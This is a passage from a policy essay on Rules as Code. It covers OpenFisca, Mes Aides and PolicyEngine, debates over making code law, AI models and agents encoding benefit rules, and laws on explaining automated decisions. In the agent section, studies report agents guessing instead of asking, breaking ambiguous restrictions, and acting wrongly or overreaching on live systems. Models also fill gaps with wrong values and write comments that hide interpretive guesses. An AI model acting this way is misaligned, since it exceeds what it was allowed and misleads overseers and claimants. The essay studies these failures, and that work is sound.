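Because the formula is named `formula_2017`, the engine uses it from 1 January 2017 and the older version for earlier months, so the model can still calculate what someone owed in 2016. The last line fetches the rate for the month being calculated. A reader who wants to know why the rate is 30% can open the parameter file and follow the link to the law. The 1,000 is harder to trace because the programmer wrote it directly into the formula without a reference.

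The formula is also wrong. `min_` picks the smaller of two numbers, and the rule needs the larger, `max_`.

| Monthly salary | Tax in December 2016 | Tax in January 2017 under the rule | Tax in January 2017 under the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 500 | 300 | 0 |
| 600 | 150 | 0 | −120 |

The code exempts everyone who earns more than 1,000 and pays money to everyone who earns less. OpenFisca's standard way to catch this is a test case, a short file that gives a month, some inputs and the expected result. People who cannot program could probably read one. The OpenFisca page that introduces the tax has a test for January 2017 in which a person with no income owes nothing. The faulty formula would return −300 and fail that test.

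But a test can only catch results that differ from what its writer expects. If whoever writes the test for Ana's benefit counts in nights, the expected result will be based on nights too.

### What the model assumes

A parameter keeps its last value until somebody adds a new one. In the documentation's example, the rate for January 2022 is still the one set in 2017. That is correct if the law has not changed, but if it has, the model keeps using the old rate without warning, much as the Australian compliance system kept applying the old law. A reader can at least see when the model's rate last changed.

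OpenFisca also returns a default value in some cases where Catala would stop. If a tax is requested for a month before its first formula begins, the engine returns the default, normally zero. OpenFisca's *Introducing an input variable* shows a household's housing status with "tenant" as the default, and notes that this variable must have one. An application that doesn't ask about housing could therefore treat homeowners as tenants. This evidence default is easier to find than most because it has its own line in the file.

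Time periods are riskier. The engine can automatically divide a yearly figure among months, and the changelog that PyUp reproduces shows that the developers let users of the starter template enter a yearly salary this way. Suppose someone earns 4,000 a month for six months of 2017 and nothing the rest of the year. Under the flat tax, with its exemption applied correctly, they owe 900 in each working month, or 5,400 in total. If the user enters 24,000 for the year, the model assigns 2,000 to each month and calculates a total tax of 3,600. Robodebt's averaging made the same mistake. OpenFisca's documentation advises against relying on these conversions because they make results less consistent and predictable, but the feature remains available.

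### From policy simulation to Mes Aides

OpenFisca began in May 2011 at the Centre d'analyse stratégique, a French government policy institute, as a desktop program for simulating tax and benefit policy. According to OpenFisca's website, a government open-data team adopted it in 2014 and let other programs query the model over the internet. Since 2019, members of the French parliament have been able to use LexImpact, a tool built on OpenFisca, to estimate within seconds how a proposed reform would affect the whole population.

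Its best-known use was Mes Aides, a website that estimated which benefits a person could claim. Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022) records that the site covered 28 benefits and took less than seven minutes to use. About two full-time staff ran it on €1.23 million between 2014 and 2019. Visitors completed 4.6 million simulations in the last three of those years, so each simulation cost at most €0.27, not counting work that others did on the shared model.

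In 2020 the government closed the site after a dispute over who had the authority to calculate benefit estimates. Arbitration gave sole authority to the Ministry of Solidarity and Health, which had a rival simulator, Mes Droits Sociaux. One ministry was now clearly responsible for the calculation, but users had to log in, and Digital Government Hub reports that the new site's source code is not public. This seems to conflict with the account in *Catala*, whose developers found the official simulator's code in OpenFisca. The website's own code may be private while its calculations use the public model. Even then, outsiders could not confirm that the site runs the version they can read.

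A version for young people, Aides Jeunes, stayed in service using roughly the old Mes Aides code. By November 2022 it listed more than 700 kinds of aid and handled over 80,000 simulations a month, according to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory for public sector innovation. About two-thirds of users started at least one application, and two-thirds of those finished it, or 44% of all users. If those figures come from the team's follow-up surveys, they may be too high, because users had to agree to take part.

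### Other countries and PolicyEngine

Contributors have built OpenFisca packages for countries including Tunisia, Senegal, Italy, Mali and Uruguay. At a 2016 event, a small team modelled Senegal's income tax in under 36 hours. In Australia, New South Wales used OpenFisca for its Community Gaming Regulation 2020, which sets the conditions for charities and businesses to run games. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) describes the regulation as the state's first Rules as Code legislation, drafted in human-readable and machine-readable forms.

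The largest derived project is PolicyEngine, a non-profit that models British and American taxes and benefits. According to PolicyEngine, its engine is a *fork* of OpenFisca's, a copy that its own developers maintain. A correction to one engine therefore does not automatically reach the other. Digital Government Hub's *Project Snapshot* (2022) on PolicyEngine notes that users can look up any variable and find a link to the section of law that defines it. Ahmadi, Ghenis and colleagues described the software in *policyengine* (September 2026).

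HM Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, is exploring greater use of the UK model to advise ministers on tax and welfare measures. Its public record lists the Chief Data Officer as the senior responsible owner. That official can answer for how the Treasury uses the model, but presumably has no authority to decide what the benefit regulations mean.

### A simulator does not pay anyone

The mes-aides.gouv.fr poster *Évaluez vos droits aux aides sociales en quelques minutes* advertised information about which benefits people were eligible for and what steps to take, but it did not promise them money. A simulator relies on whatever the user enters, whereas an agency checks records, asks for proof and applies deadlines. Only the agency's decision has legal effect.

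Comparing a simulator's result with the agency's decision can still expose an unstated choice of interpretation. Suppose a simulator counts calendar days and calculates that Ana is due €200, but the agency counts nights and refuses her claim. She may have entered the wrong dates, or one program may be out of date or contain a bug. If an adviser rules those out, the remaining explanation is that one program counts days and the other counts nights, which Ana could not have learned from her decision letter. The agency then has to explain why it counts nights.

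This works only if the simulator's developers interpreted the law independently. The Mes Aides team asked the agencies that run the benefits for details of the rules, which made its estimates more reliable. It also made the site less useful as a check on those agencies, because a simulator that copies an agency's interpretation will match the agency's results even when both are wrong. A site that helps people claim benefits should probably predict what the agency will do, but a model for auditing the agency should start from the law.

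Researchers make such comparisons between models too. TAXSIM is a long-established American tax simulator, and PolicyEngine's *The next chapter of TAXSIM* reports that the two projects have compared results for thousands of households since 2021 and have also made a three-way check with the Atlanta Fed's benefits database. The page gives no count of disagreements, which would be the most useful result. PolicyEngine's replacement for TAXSIM uses TAXSIM itself to calculate years before 2021, so agreement on those years is not evidence that either model is correct.

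None of these comparisons tests the software that agencies use to calculate people's benefits or taxes. Testing it would require an agency to run the same invented households through its own system and publish the results, which it could do without releasing its code.

### Should the coded version have legal force?

OpenFisca's encodings have no official standing. In 2018, New Zealand's Service Innovation Lab explored something more ambitious in Better Rules, a three-week project that brought together policy staff, legal drafters, service designers and programmers. Reseller News reported that the project found existing ways of writing rules, which predate digital services, can leave a gap between a policy's intent and what an agency implements. The team wanted rules that people and machines could both use with "equivalent reliance", which seems to mean that people could depend on the code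 as much as on the text. Somebody would then have to take responsibility for the code and decide who bears the loss when it disagrees with the text.

The OECD also argued for an official coded version in 2020. Critics of the idea have different objections. Diver's *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, a study for the COHUBICOL project, ranks the options by how much they could change the law. At one end, drafters label the parts of a statute so that computers can search it. Further along, they use code to check a draft's logic, and beyond that they publish encodings for businesses or use them to deliver services. At the far end, a legislature enacts the code itself. Diver sees little danger in labelling and real benefits in logic checks, which can catch a reference to a missing section before the error ends up in court.

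His main objection is that code fixes what the words mean. People can argue about "half of the month" because the text allows more than one reading, but whoever encodes it picks one before that argument has happened. If the code were the law, Ana could no longer argue that the rule means days, because the rule would be a line of code that counts nights. Courts would lose much of their power to adapt a rule to cases its drafters had not foreseen.

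Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes reached a similar conclusion in their 2021 report for New Zealand. The New Zealand Law Foundation's *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021) summarises their warning that enacting legislation in code would put the country's constitutional arrangements at risk. Yet they also wanted drafters to use code for two laws then under review, the Resource Management Act and a law on internet filtering. These positions are consistent if the code only models the law and has no legal force. According to Scoop, they argued that government, universities and civil society could build such models in the open and check whether a digital system is lawful before anyone uses it.

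Many advocates of Rules as Code never wanted code to be law. Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter in Jersey, describes the approach as "about applying human intelligence, rather than AI", and wants the code to follow the legislation without adding assumptions about procedure. *10 Questions and Answers about Rules as Code*, by the blogger gauntlet173, describes a disagreement among advocates about where to start. One camp wants to code laws only as they are drafted, and another would also code existing ones. The first camp has a good argument, because a drafter who notices the gap between days and nights can still change the sentence.

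Giving the legal text priority over the code answers the strongest version of the objection about courts, but the code can still gain authority in practice without having any in law. Diver gives the example of a benefits calculator whose output people treat as legally accurate when it may not be. Judges can be influenced too. In the Universal Credit case, the Court of Appeal read a regulation partly in light of the software it was written for, though the software had no legal force. An official encoding would carry more weight than OpenFisca's, so its mistakes would be harder to correct. People can more easily dismiss a private model's answers, including the correct ones.

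Another worry is that coding favours rules that are easy to compute. The Better Rules team accepted that some rules do not suit machines. Diver replies that a programmer can formalise any rule, so what matters is who decides which ones to formalise and what the effects are. A drafting team that has to produce working code every week may come to prefer rules like "under 18" to rules like "hardship", which require judgement about the person. Advocates can answer that coding a draft shows where it needs human judgement, so drafters can protect that judgement. The law students' decision to replace a "minimal standard of living" with the poverty line suggests that people do not always do so. However, the students were interpreting an old statute, whereas a drafting team would be working with the people who made the policy.

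Governments had produced little evidence either way by 2022. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Rules as Code (RaC)* (Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf, 2022) called government involvement tentative and noted that there were few running applications to show the public.

### DataLex and explanations people can use

Mowbray and colleagues worry more about who owns encoded legislation than about the courts. They run or work with AustLII, which publishes Australian law online for free, and they remember when governments and publishers controlled access to legislation. If agencies and large firms own the encodings, they argue, people will be able to read the law for free but not to apply it with the tools those owners use. They want governments to release encodings under open licences and to keep the code for the legislation separate from the code for delivering a service, so that a legal advice centre can reuse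 the legislation code on its own.

Their own platform, DataLex, uses a language called yscript that resembles ordinary English. Encoders are encouraged to follow the structure of the statute, so that each rule matches a provision. A DataLex application can display explanations as it runs, with links to its legal sources. That would help Ana more than a public repository of Python code, because she could see the steps in her own case.

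Code that stays close to the text can leave users to interpret the law themselves. Mowbray and colleagues limit Rules as Code to what the statute contains and leave out expertise in interpreting it, which they assign to "expert systems". An application that follows the wording of Ana's rule might ask her whether she has the child for at least half of the month. The encoder then avoids a silent choice by leaving the interpretation to Ana, as most of the programmer-only teams in Escher's experiment did with "undue hardship". If the application asks for the number of nights, its explanation can show her the count, but it will link to a provision that doesn't mention nights. An honest explanation also needs to say that somebody chose to count nights, and why.

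### What open code does when few people can read it

Most people who use a simulator will never look at its code. According to code.gouv.fr, 71 people have contributed to the code of Aides Jeunes in about 12 years, fewer than one for every thousand simulations the site handled each month in 2022. Nearly all users benefit from open code only if someone else reads it on their behalf.

Sometimes somebody finds an error, as Catala's developers did with the missing overseas exception, and a correction to the shared model can reach every application that uses it. A welfare rights group could find an error on behalf of its clients, and the correction would also help people who had never heard of the group. But publishing code only lets people check it and doesn't mean that anyone has. The faulty tax formula was on a public page written to teach newcomers.

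OpenFisca meets some of the conditions for interpretive accountability. Its contributors discuss changes in public, so there is a record of who changed a rule and when, and anyone can challenge the change. The record is less consistent about reasons, because a link to a statute shows where a rule comes from but not why the encoder preferred one reading. The project also cannot supply an owner for the interpretation. A volunteer who accepts a change to a formula has no legal authority to settle what the law means, and the agency that has that authority may use different software.

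Open models are most useful for questioning an agency, and they depend on the agency having to reply. Publishing the code that makes the decisions would do more, since outsiders would not have to guess whether the model matches it. Independent models would still be useful because they can reveal another interpretation of the rules besides the one in the agency's code.

They also need steady funding, because tax and benefit rules change every year. The French government's digital directorate stopped funding OpenFisca's growth and maintenance in 2020, reasoning that the organisations using it should pay collectively. By 2022 the project's own history described the engine as "increasingly outdated". Work continues, and code.gouv.fr lists recent updates to the Tunisian model and to the template for modelling new countries. A non-profit association now looks after the project. According to OpenFisca,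 the association's Open Collective fundraising page showed only about €15,800 in contributions by June 2026, less than Mes Aides had received in an average month.

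## AI models and agents as translators of policy

OpenFisca's contributors edit its code by hand whenever the law changes. A *large language model*, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft this kind of code from the legal text in minutes. An *agent* is a model connected to tools that let it open files, run programs and work through a long task without a person directing each step. Like human programmers, models and agents have to settle whatever the legal text leaves open.

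### Georgetown's experiments with the models of 2024

Two groups at Georgetown University tested AI models on the rules for food stamps and Medicaid in seven US states, and published the results in March 2025. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes four experiments with GPT-4o and the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini available in 2024. The scores are out of date, but some of the mistakes are still instructive.

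In the first experiment, the researchers asked general questions, such as who qualifies for Medicaid in Texas, and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The answers averaged above 4 for being current and specific to the state, but only about 3 for completeness. When the researchers asked for all the eligibility criteria at once, the completeness score fell to 2.

For the second, the team gave GPT-4o the states' own policy manuals. Average accuracy on food stamps was above 4 in every state, but completeness was as low as 1.7 in Georgia. In one answer, the criteria for getting food stamps in Georgia included being aged 53 to 59 and already receiving them. The model had apparently taken these from the rules of a related work programme.

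In the third experiment, GPT-4o filled in a template with blanks for items such as income limits. It got every income and asset limit wrong for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas without passages from the policy manuals, but filled in almost everything correctly when given them. One exception was how long Georgia approves a household before it must renew. The passage with that information was missing from the document collection, and the model gave a wrong answer instead of reporting the gap.

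GPT-4o wrote Python programs to decide whether a food stamp applicant in Georgia has to register for work. The researchers gave the model an excerpt from the manual and checked that the excerpt contained everything the programs needed.

| Instructions to the model | Program's results | Did it run? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A short request | Incorrect | Yes, but unreliably |
| Eight detailed steps | Partly correct | Yes |
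| Summarise the policy, write pseudocode, then write code | Incorrect | No |

The detailed instructions worked best, but they also had the model decide which inputs were optional and "define default values" for those. The model therefore chooses what the program assumes when evidence is missing. If an applicant skips a question about their health, for instance, the program might assume they can work, even though nobody at the agency decided that it should.

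The team often could not tell whether a wrong result came from misreading the policy or from faulty code. It also had no test cases written by policy experts. Twelve teams had shown their own prototypes at a Georgetown event in September 2024. Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network Showcases Twelve Generative AI Experiments for Benefits Policy* similarly concluded from them that supplying the policy documents and a template improves the results, but that people still have to check them.

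### Systems that check their own drafts

Later systems add automatic checks and repairs. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) converted four documents into machine-readable rules: part of the EU's AI Act, a US framework for managing AI risks, the US health privacy rule and Microsoft's internal AI standard. One model writes each rule as a record of who must do what, under which conditions and with which exceptions. A second model looks for faults, a third repairs them, and the software then merges duplicates.

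The system produced 427 distinct rules. It was fairly good at finding the passages that people had marked as containing rules, scoring between 0.75 and 0.84 out of 1. The contents of its records were much less similar to the human versions, scoring 0.24 to 0.30. Differences in wording may explain part of the low similarity, but the figures do not fit the paper's claim that the rules "closely match strong human baselines".

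A model also judged whether each rule had an objective pass-or-fail test. It found one for 86% of the health privacy rules but only a third of the AI Act rules. For the rest, somebody would probably have to decide what counts as compliance before a program could check it.

Even removing duplicates can involve interpretation. The system extracted two duties from one article of the AI Act and merged them into one rule. The first was to verify and document that other data would not be enough to detect bias. The second was to explain in the official processing records why sensitive data were necessary. A regulator could well treat these as separate duties, since a company might document its tests but leave the explanation out of the official records.

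*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) used AI-written code to find violations of privacy and AI law. GPT-5 turned each article of law into code and a checklist, reviewing and revising its work for up to ten rounds. A much smaller model then answered the checklist from a description of a case, and the code used those answers to work out which articles the organisation had broken. The F1 scores below combine the share of reported violations that were real with the share of real violations that the system reported.

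| Method | EU AI Act | EU data protection law | Korean privacy law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the small model directly | 46.0 | 43.5 | 29.4 |
| Best of the other methods tested | 87.6 | 57.8 | 43.0 |
| Code-as-Auditor | 90.7 | 61.2 | 55.3 |

The Korean cases came from 406 real decisions by the privacy regulator. The system found 80% of the violations, but its F1 score of 55.3 implies that only about 42% of the violations it reported were real. Its advantage over strong models was small. On a telemarketing test, it was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5 answering directly.

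More self-review did not always help. The Korean score was 16 points lower with fourteen rounds than with ten. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the review can show that code is well formed but not that it preserves the statute's meaning.

They also had to decide what the system should do when the case description does not mention a fact. It does not count the condition as violated, because the accuser bears the burden of proof. That is reasonable for a regulator investigating a company. In a benefits system, the same rule could favour either the claimant or the agency, depending on whether the program was checking a claim or alleging a debt. The system also cannot tell whether a fact is missing from the record or the small model overlooked it.

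High test scores can also measure something narrower than correct decisions. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* reports that AI-generated code for 13 US state data breach laws passed 89.4% of its tests, an average of about two failures in the 21 tests for each provision. The tests check whether the code labels parts of the text correctly, for example as an obligation or a permission, but do not apply the law to a case.

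### Three wrong translations that passed review

Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked a January 2024 version of GPT-4 to translate four English rules into code. Wiles corrected the model where the code looked wrong and eventually accepted all four translations. While preparing the paper, he found that three of them were wrong:

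- People who are not wearing a tie, or who are blond, ought to leave the room. The code told everybody to leave. Three of the model's four tests involved people who should leave anyway, so the results looked healthy.
- If a manager has to do something, the manager's secretary must write it down. The model noted beside one test that there should be no obligation because "Dave is not a manager". The code created the obligation anyway, because it never checked whether Dave was one.
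- A satellite must stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station would count as touching it.

The study covered only four sentences and one old model, so it is weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. It is better evidence about reviewers, because Wiles missed all three errors even though he knew the subject, wanted the code to be right and had the test results in front of him.

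These were bugs, since nobody would defend the code as an interpretation of the sentences. Wiles also noticed that the model left out time unless he asked for it. The first rule does not specify when a person must be without a tie or how soon they have to leave, so code that leaves out time builds in an unstated answer to both questions.

### What a better model can fix

Bugs should become rarer as models improve. In experiments by Datla and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o-mini with the newer GPT-5-mini raised the similarity between the AI's account of what a rule required and the human account from 0.40 to 0.54. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes five runs in which a model wrote a rule from a single policy sentence. All five rules passed six hidden test cases, two of the rules only after the model fixed a syntax error. A benefits manual is much harder to translate than one sentence, but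 there is no obvious reason why progress should stop at single sentences.

A better model will also write better code to work out Ana's benefit, whether the code counts nights or days, but it still has no authority to choose which to count.

A sufficiently good model could predict what a court would decide, perhaps more accurately than the agency's own lawyers, and an official could usefully cite the prediction as a reason for a choice. But most choices in a large program never reach a court, so there may be no ruling to predict. Predictions also tend to follow existing practice. For most of the 2010s, the best prediction was that Dutch judges would require a parent who could not prove €200 of her costs to repay everything. A model that predicted this would have been right about the judges until 2019, but parents would still have needed an official or minister they could ask to change the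 rule.

Testing cannot always show which reading of a rule is correct. South Korea changed its definition of small and medium-sized firms in 2015 but let existing ones keep their status until 31 March 2018. Lawyers can disagree about whether firms above the new limits then lost that status or received three more years of grace. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* compares both readings with the status that listed companies disclosed in their annual reports. In the 189 cases where the readings gave different answers, the disclosures matched the author's preferred reading, that the status ended, 130 times. The disclosures are useful evidence of how companies understood the rule, but they do not settle what it means.

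The study also warns against grading AI-written rules only against the grader's own interpretation, since a model whose rules happen to match it will score well.

### Whether agents ask or guess

A programmer who notices a gap can ask somebody. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether agents do this. They used general software tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about legal translation.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 48 tasks with instructions that were complete, incomplete or ambiguous. It tested five models in four *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools, in 20,160 runs. The most relevant results here are those for restrictions on what the agent may do.

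| Instructions about restrictions | Finished the task | Obeyed the restrictions | Did both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row is a harsh test, because an agent can hardly obey a restriction that nobody has mentioned. The middle row is closer to encoding an ambiguous statute. In that row, the agents broke the restrictions in more than half the runs but finished almost as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, so a manager who checked only whether the work was finished would have noticed little difference.

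Across all the incomplete instructions, agents in three of the harnesses asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs, while agents in the fourth asked in 26.6%. An agency's choice of the software that runs its agents, as well as its choice of model, can therefore affect how often they ask.

Agents do not seem to become much more careful when there are signs that a mistake would be serious. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on vague instructions for maintaining computer systems, such as deleting "the old one" when several items fit. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than they should have in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Signs that the action would affect a shared or live system barely made them less likely to act.

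Agents do much better when told to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required agents to question a simulated client before building software for 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs. Without contact with the client, GPT-5.6 Luna delivered software that passed every test on 6 tasks. It succeeded on 49 after asking questions and on 75 when given the full requirements. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, succeeding on 67 tasks after asking questions.

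Developers can also train agents to ask about vague instructions. One method, *CLEAT* (2026), led an agent to do so for 85.6% of them in a standard test. But agents can still overlook the questions that matter most for benefits, such as what "income" or "a night in care" means. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex agent covered only 41.9% of the points it needed to clarify about the meaning of data.

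A freelancer's client can decide what the software should do, but the person instructing an agent on a government benefits project may be a vendor's programmer. If the agent asks whether to count nights or days, the programmer can type "nights". Nobody is then accountable for the choice, even though the agent did its job well by asking.

### Use in government

Most published examples of governments encoding their rules are still small. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes most Rules as Code work as pilots. The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) suggests that AI may make it possible to convert and maintain legal rules on a scale that was previously difficult.

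In the GovOps prototype, a model drafts rules from the text of a statute, people review them, and the editor requires two approvals. This design is sensible, provided at least one approver has authority over the interpretation. The non-profit Rules Foundation (2026) plans to check encoded law with automated tests, then against outside references, and finally with AI reviewers.

Researchers are using models to write and repair tax software. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* describes Synedrion, a system that builds software for the 2021 US tax year. It checks the software partly against general relations that a model infers. One such relation might be that a higher income should never reduce the tax owed. Synedrion's developers do not ask whether such a relation depends on one reading of the law. If it does, the system could treat code that correctly follows another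 reading as an error and change it.

Agencies may be most tempted to use AI to replace old systems. An official in one US state described updating the code in these systems as "a scramble", according to Digital Government Hub, which suggests that AI could help translate them into modern languages. Whoever orders the work has to decide whether the new program should reproduce the old one's results or follow the current law. Reproducing the results means the agent will carry over every interpretive choice and bug. To follow the current law, the agent has to interpret it again, and some people's payments may change. Neither option is purely technical, although a contract to "modernise the code" could make it look that way.

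### The same choice everywhere

When ten agencies or vendors encode a rule separately, some may read it differently, and their disagreement shows that the rule has more than one possible reading. If they all use the same model, they may all encode the same reading, and no disagreement would reveal the others.

If ten human coders work independently and each has a 70% chance of counting nights, all ten will do so about 3% of the time. If a model counts nights in 95% of its drafts, ten separate drafts will all do so about 60% of the time. Someone comparing ten matching drafts could easily conclude that the rule is clear.

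Using several models may not be enough to catch a misinterpretation. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* cites a test of nine models on 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from around the time the country's Civil Code took effect. All nine were strongly biased towards the newer law. If models share a bias like this, their agreement on an interpretation is weaker evidence that it is correct than agreement among nine lawyers who worked separately.

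One advantage of uniformity is that claimants in different places would get the same treatment. But an independent simulator could no longer expose a shared mistake if its developers had used the same AI model.

### More code than people can review

An agent can write code faster than people can read it. A lawyer and a programmer working together needed about half an hour per page of law to encode French housing benefits. If checking an AI-written encoding took as long per page, a pair would need about 700 hours, or more than 17 working weeks, to check one of California's 1,395-page food stamp manual. An agency that bought the agent to save time would be under pressure to check only a sample.

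Asking people to approve every step may not solve this. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests may deserve approval, but a reviewer who says yes that often can easily miss one that should be refused.

AI reviewers also miss faults. In a study in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, researchers planted structural faults in sets of rules, including a rule that could never apply because of the rules around it. In sets of 64 rules, AI reviewers found the rule that could never apply in only two or three of ten cases. Ordinary software that inspects code without running it found every planted fault. Agencies should use such software, because an exception for disabled people has no effect if the program can never reach it. But the software would not flag a program for counting nights, because that is not a structural fault.

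### Comments that hide a guess

Programmers write comments in code to explain it to other people, and models produce them fluently. An agent might write this for Ana's benefit:

`# Carer qualifies with at least half of the month, as the Act requires`

`if nights_in_care / days_in_month >= 0.5: pay(200)`

A lawyer who compares the comment with the Act will find that they agree, but the choice of interpretation is in the variable name on the next line, `nights_in_care`. Human programmers write comments like this too, but an agent can add one to every line, which makes the whole program look as though someone has checked it against the law.

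An agent can explain a requirement correctly and still write code that fails to meet it. Li and colleagues ran each agent twice from the same conversation with the client, once to answer questions about the requirements and once to write the software. For 6.1% to 7.8% of the requirements, the agent answered correctly but the software failed the matching tests. An agency therefore cannot rely on an agent's answers to show that its code is correct.

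A more useful comment would be "The Act does not specify whether to count nights or days. This draft counts nights. Nobody has approved that choice." An agency can instruct its agents to write such comments, but the comments will cover only the choices the agents identify.

### Using agents to find the choices

AI models write code so quickly that it is hard to review, but the same speed makes it easier to explore other interpretations of a policy. An agency could ask an agent to list every term that a statute leaves undefined, then write one program for each plausible reading. Until recently, the agency would have had to pay a second team to do that.

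Testing the programs against one another also takes little effort. There are 465 possible unbroken stays of at least one night that begin and end in July. An agent could run them all through the two versions of Ana's rule that compare the number of nights or days with the length of the month, and report that the versions disagree on 16 stays, all exactly 15 nights long. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* cites work by Vernie and Grabmair (2026) that does something similar with EU law, using a solver to find the inputs on which AI-written encodings disagree. A lawyer can judge a list of disputed cases without reading any code.

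Agents can also track missing information. In Code-as-Auditor, each unanswered checklist item identifies a fact the system still needs, so an official could follow up on it before deciding.

An agent instructed to look for undefined terms would probably catch many choices that human teams miss. None of the nine programmer-only teams in Escher's experiment recognised "undue hardship" as ambiguous, and such an agent would have a good chance of flagging it. To find choices that can't be detected from the statute's text, the agent would also need access to the claim form and any connected systems.

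None of these studies measured how many of a benefits statute's open questions an agent can find. A long list could also be a burden, because an agent that reports 300 ambiguities may list the date format next to the choice between nights and days. The agency can ask the agent to estimate how much money depends on each choice and how many people it affects. In Ana's case the estimate would be €600,000 a month and 3,000 carers, which should be enough to get the attention of someone allowed to decide.

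## What the law requires of automated decisions

Suppose the agency refuses Ana her €200 for July. In an ordinary appeal she can argue that she qualifies, but she can challenge the choice of nights over days only if she knows that somebody made it. No single law gives her a right to know that. She would have to piece together such a right from administrative law, data protection law and newer rules on AI, and the result would depend on her country.

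### Did anyone make a decision?

Courts generally review decisions made by people with legal authority, so Ana may first have to show that such a decision was made. An Australian tax case shows that this can be difficult even when a person was involved.

In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1,157,000, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer keyed some details into a template, and the computer system produced a letter, which the officer did not read before it was sent. The letter offered to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure" as including interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later told him the letter was a mistake, and waived only a very small part of the interest.

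In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt, but Pintarich lost two to one. The majority held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

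Justice Kerr, who dissented, argued that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when software makes decisions without human thought. He also objected that an agency could now disown a letter by pointing to what its officer had been thinking. He doubted the majority's expectation that such mix-ups would be rare.

The case doesn't settle what happens when no human is involved, because an officer started this letter and the majority accepted that its test might not suit every issue. If the test were applied strictly to a program that refuses 3,000 carers overnight, nobody would have decided their claims. The agency might then have to start again, but carers the program had approved for payment could lose the money. Either way, it would still be unclear whether the rule means nights. *Deliberation and automation*, an article that uses the case to examine Australia's judicial review statute,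 argues for a more flexible, modern reading of "decision".

Legislatures can avoid the problem by treating the computer's decision as an official's. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises agencies that a system needs express legislative authority to make decisions under an act, and that the act must nominate someone, by position or title, with ultimate responsibility. The nominee is usually a minister or the head of an agency, but can also be an agency with its own legal personality. The note is drafting advice, not official policy.

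A nominated official answers for Ana's refusal, but may never have heard of the choice between nights and days.

### Must the agency disclose the program's assumptions?

In May 2017, the Dutch Council of State required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind a program called AERIUS, in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. Officials used AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen livestock farms would deposit on nearby protected nature areas, and environmental groups had challenged the farms' permits. The judges required publication because such a program could be a "black box" to the people affected, which would put them at a disadvantage in court.

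The word "choices" makes this duty wider than a duty to publish code. Ana's agency would have to disclose that it counts nights, even if nobody outside the agency could read the program. The judges wanted people to be able to check the choices and contest them. But an agency can publish only the choices it knows about, so a choice that a programmer made without noticing would probably go undisclosed. Disclosure also doesn't guarantee a good result. The same judicial division was still upholding the all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefit in 2017, even though everyone involved in those cases could see the rule.

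Since France's Digital Republic Act of 2016, an agency that bases a decision about a person on an algorithm has had to tell them so and, on request, explain the rules the algorithm follows. A 2017 decree lists what the explanation must contain, including the data used, their sources, and the parameters as applied to that person. Ana's explanation should therefore include "15 nights out of 31", the count missing from her letter. Larger public bodies must also publish the rules behind their main algorithms.

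In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council accepted, on several conditions, a law that let agencies make more decisions by algorithm alone. One condition was that the agency must control the system and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it worked in their case. An agency therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

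The condition seems to rule out an AI agent that rewrites a benefit formula and puts it into use by itself, though it probably allows an agent to draft the formula for an official to approve. But if the official approves a draft without understanding it, the agency may later be unable to explain a refusal. French law requires an agency to explain how the system worked, and the agency can do that fully without saying why it reads "half of the month" as half of the nights.

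The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

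Ana's agency might then tell her, "With one more night in July, you would have received €200." She would learn that the program counts nights, which is an improvement on her letter. But the statement changes her data, not the rule. To challenge the choice to count nights, she needs to know that she would have received €200 for the same July if the program had counted calendar days.

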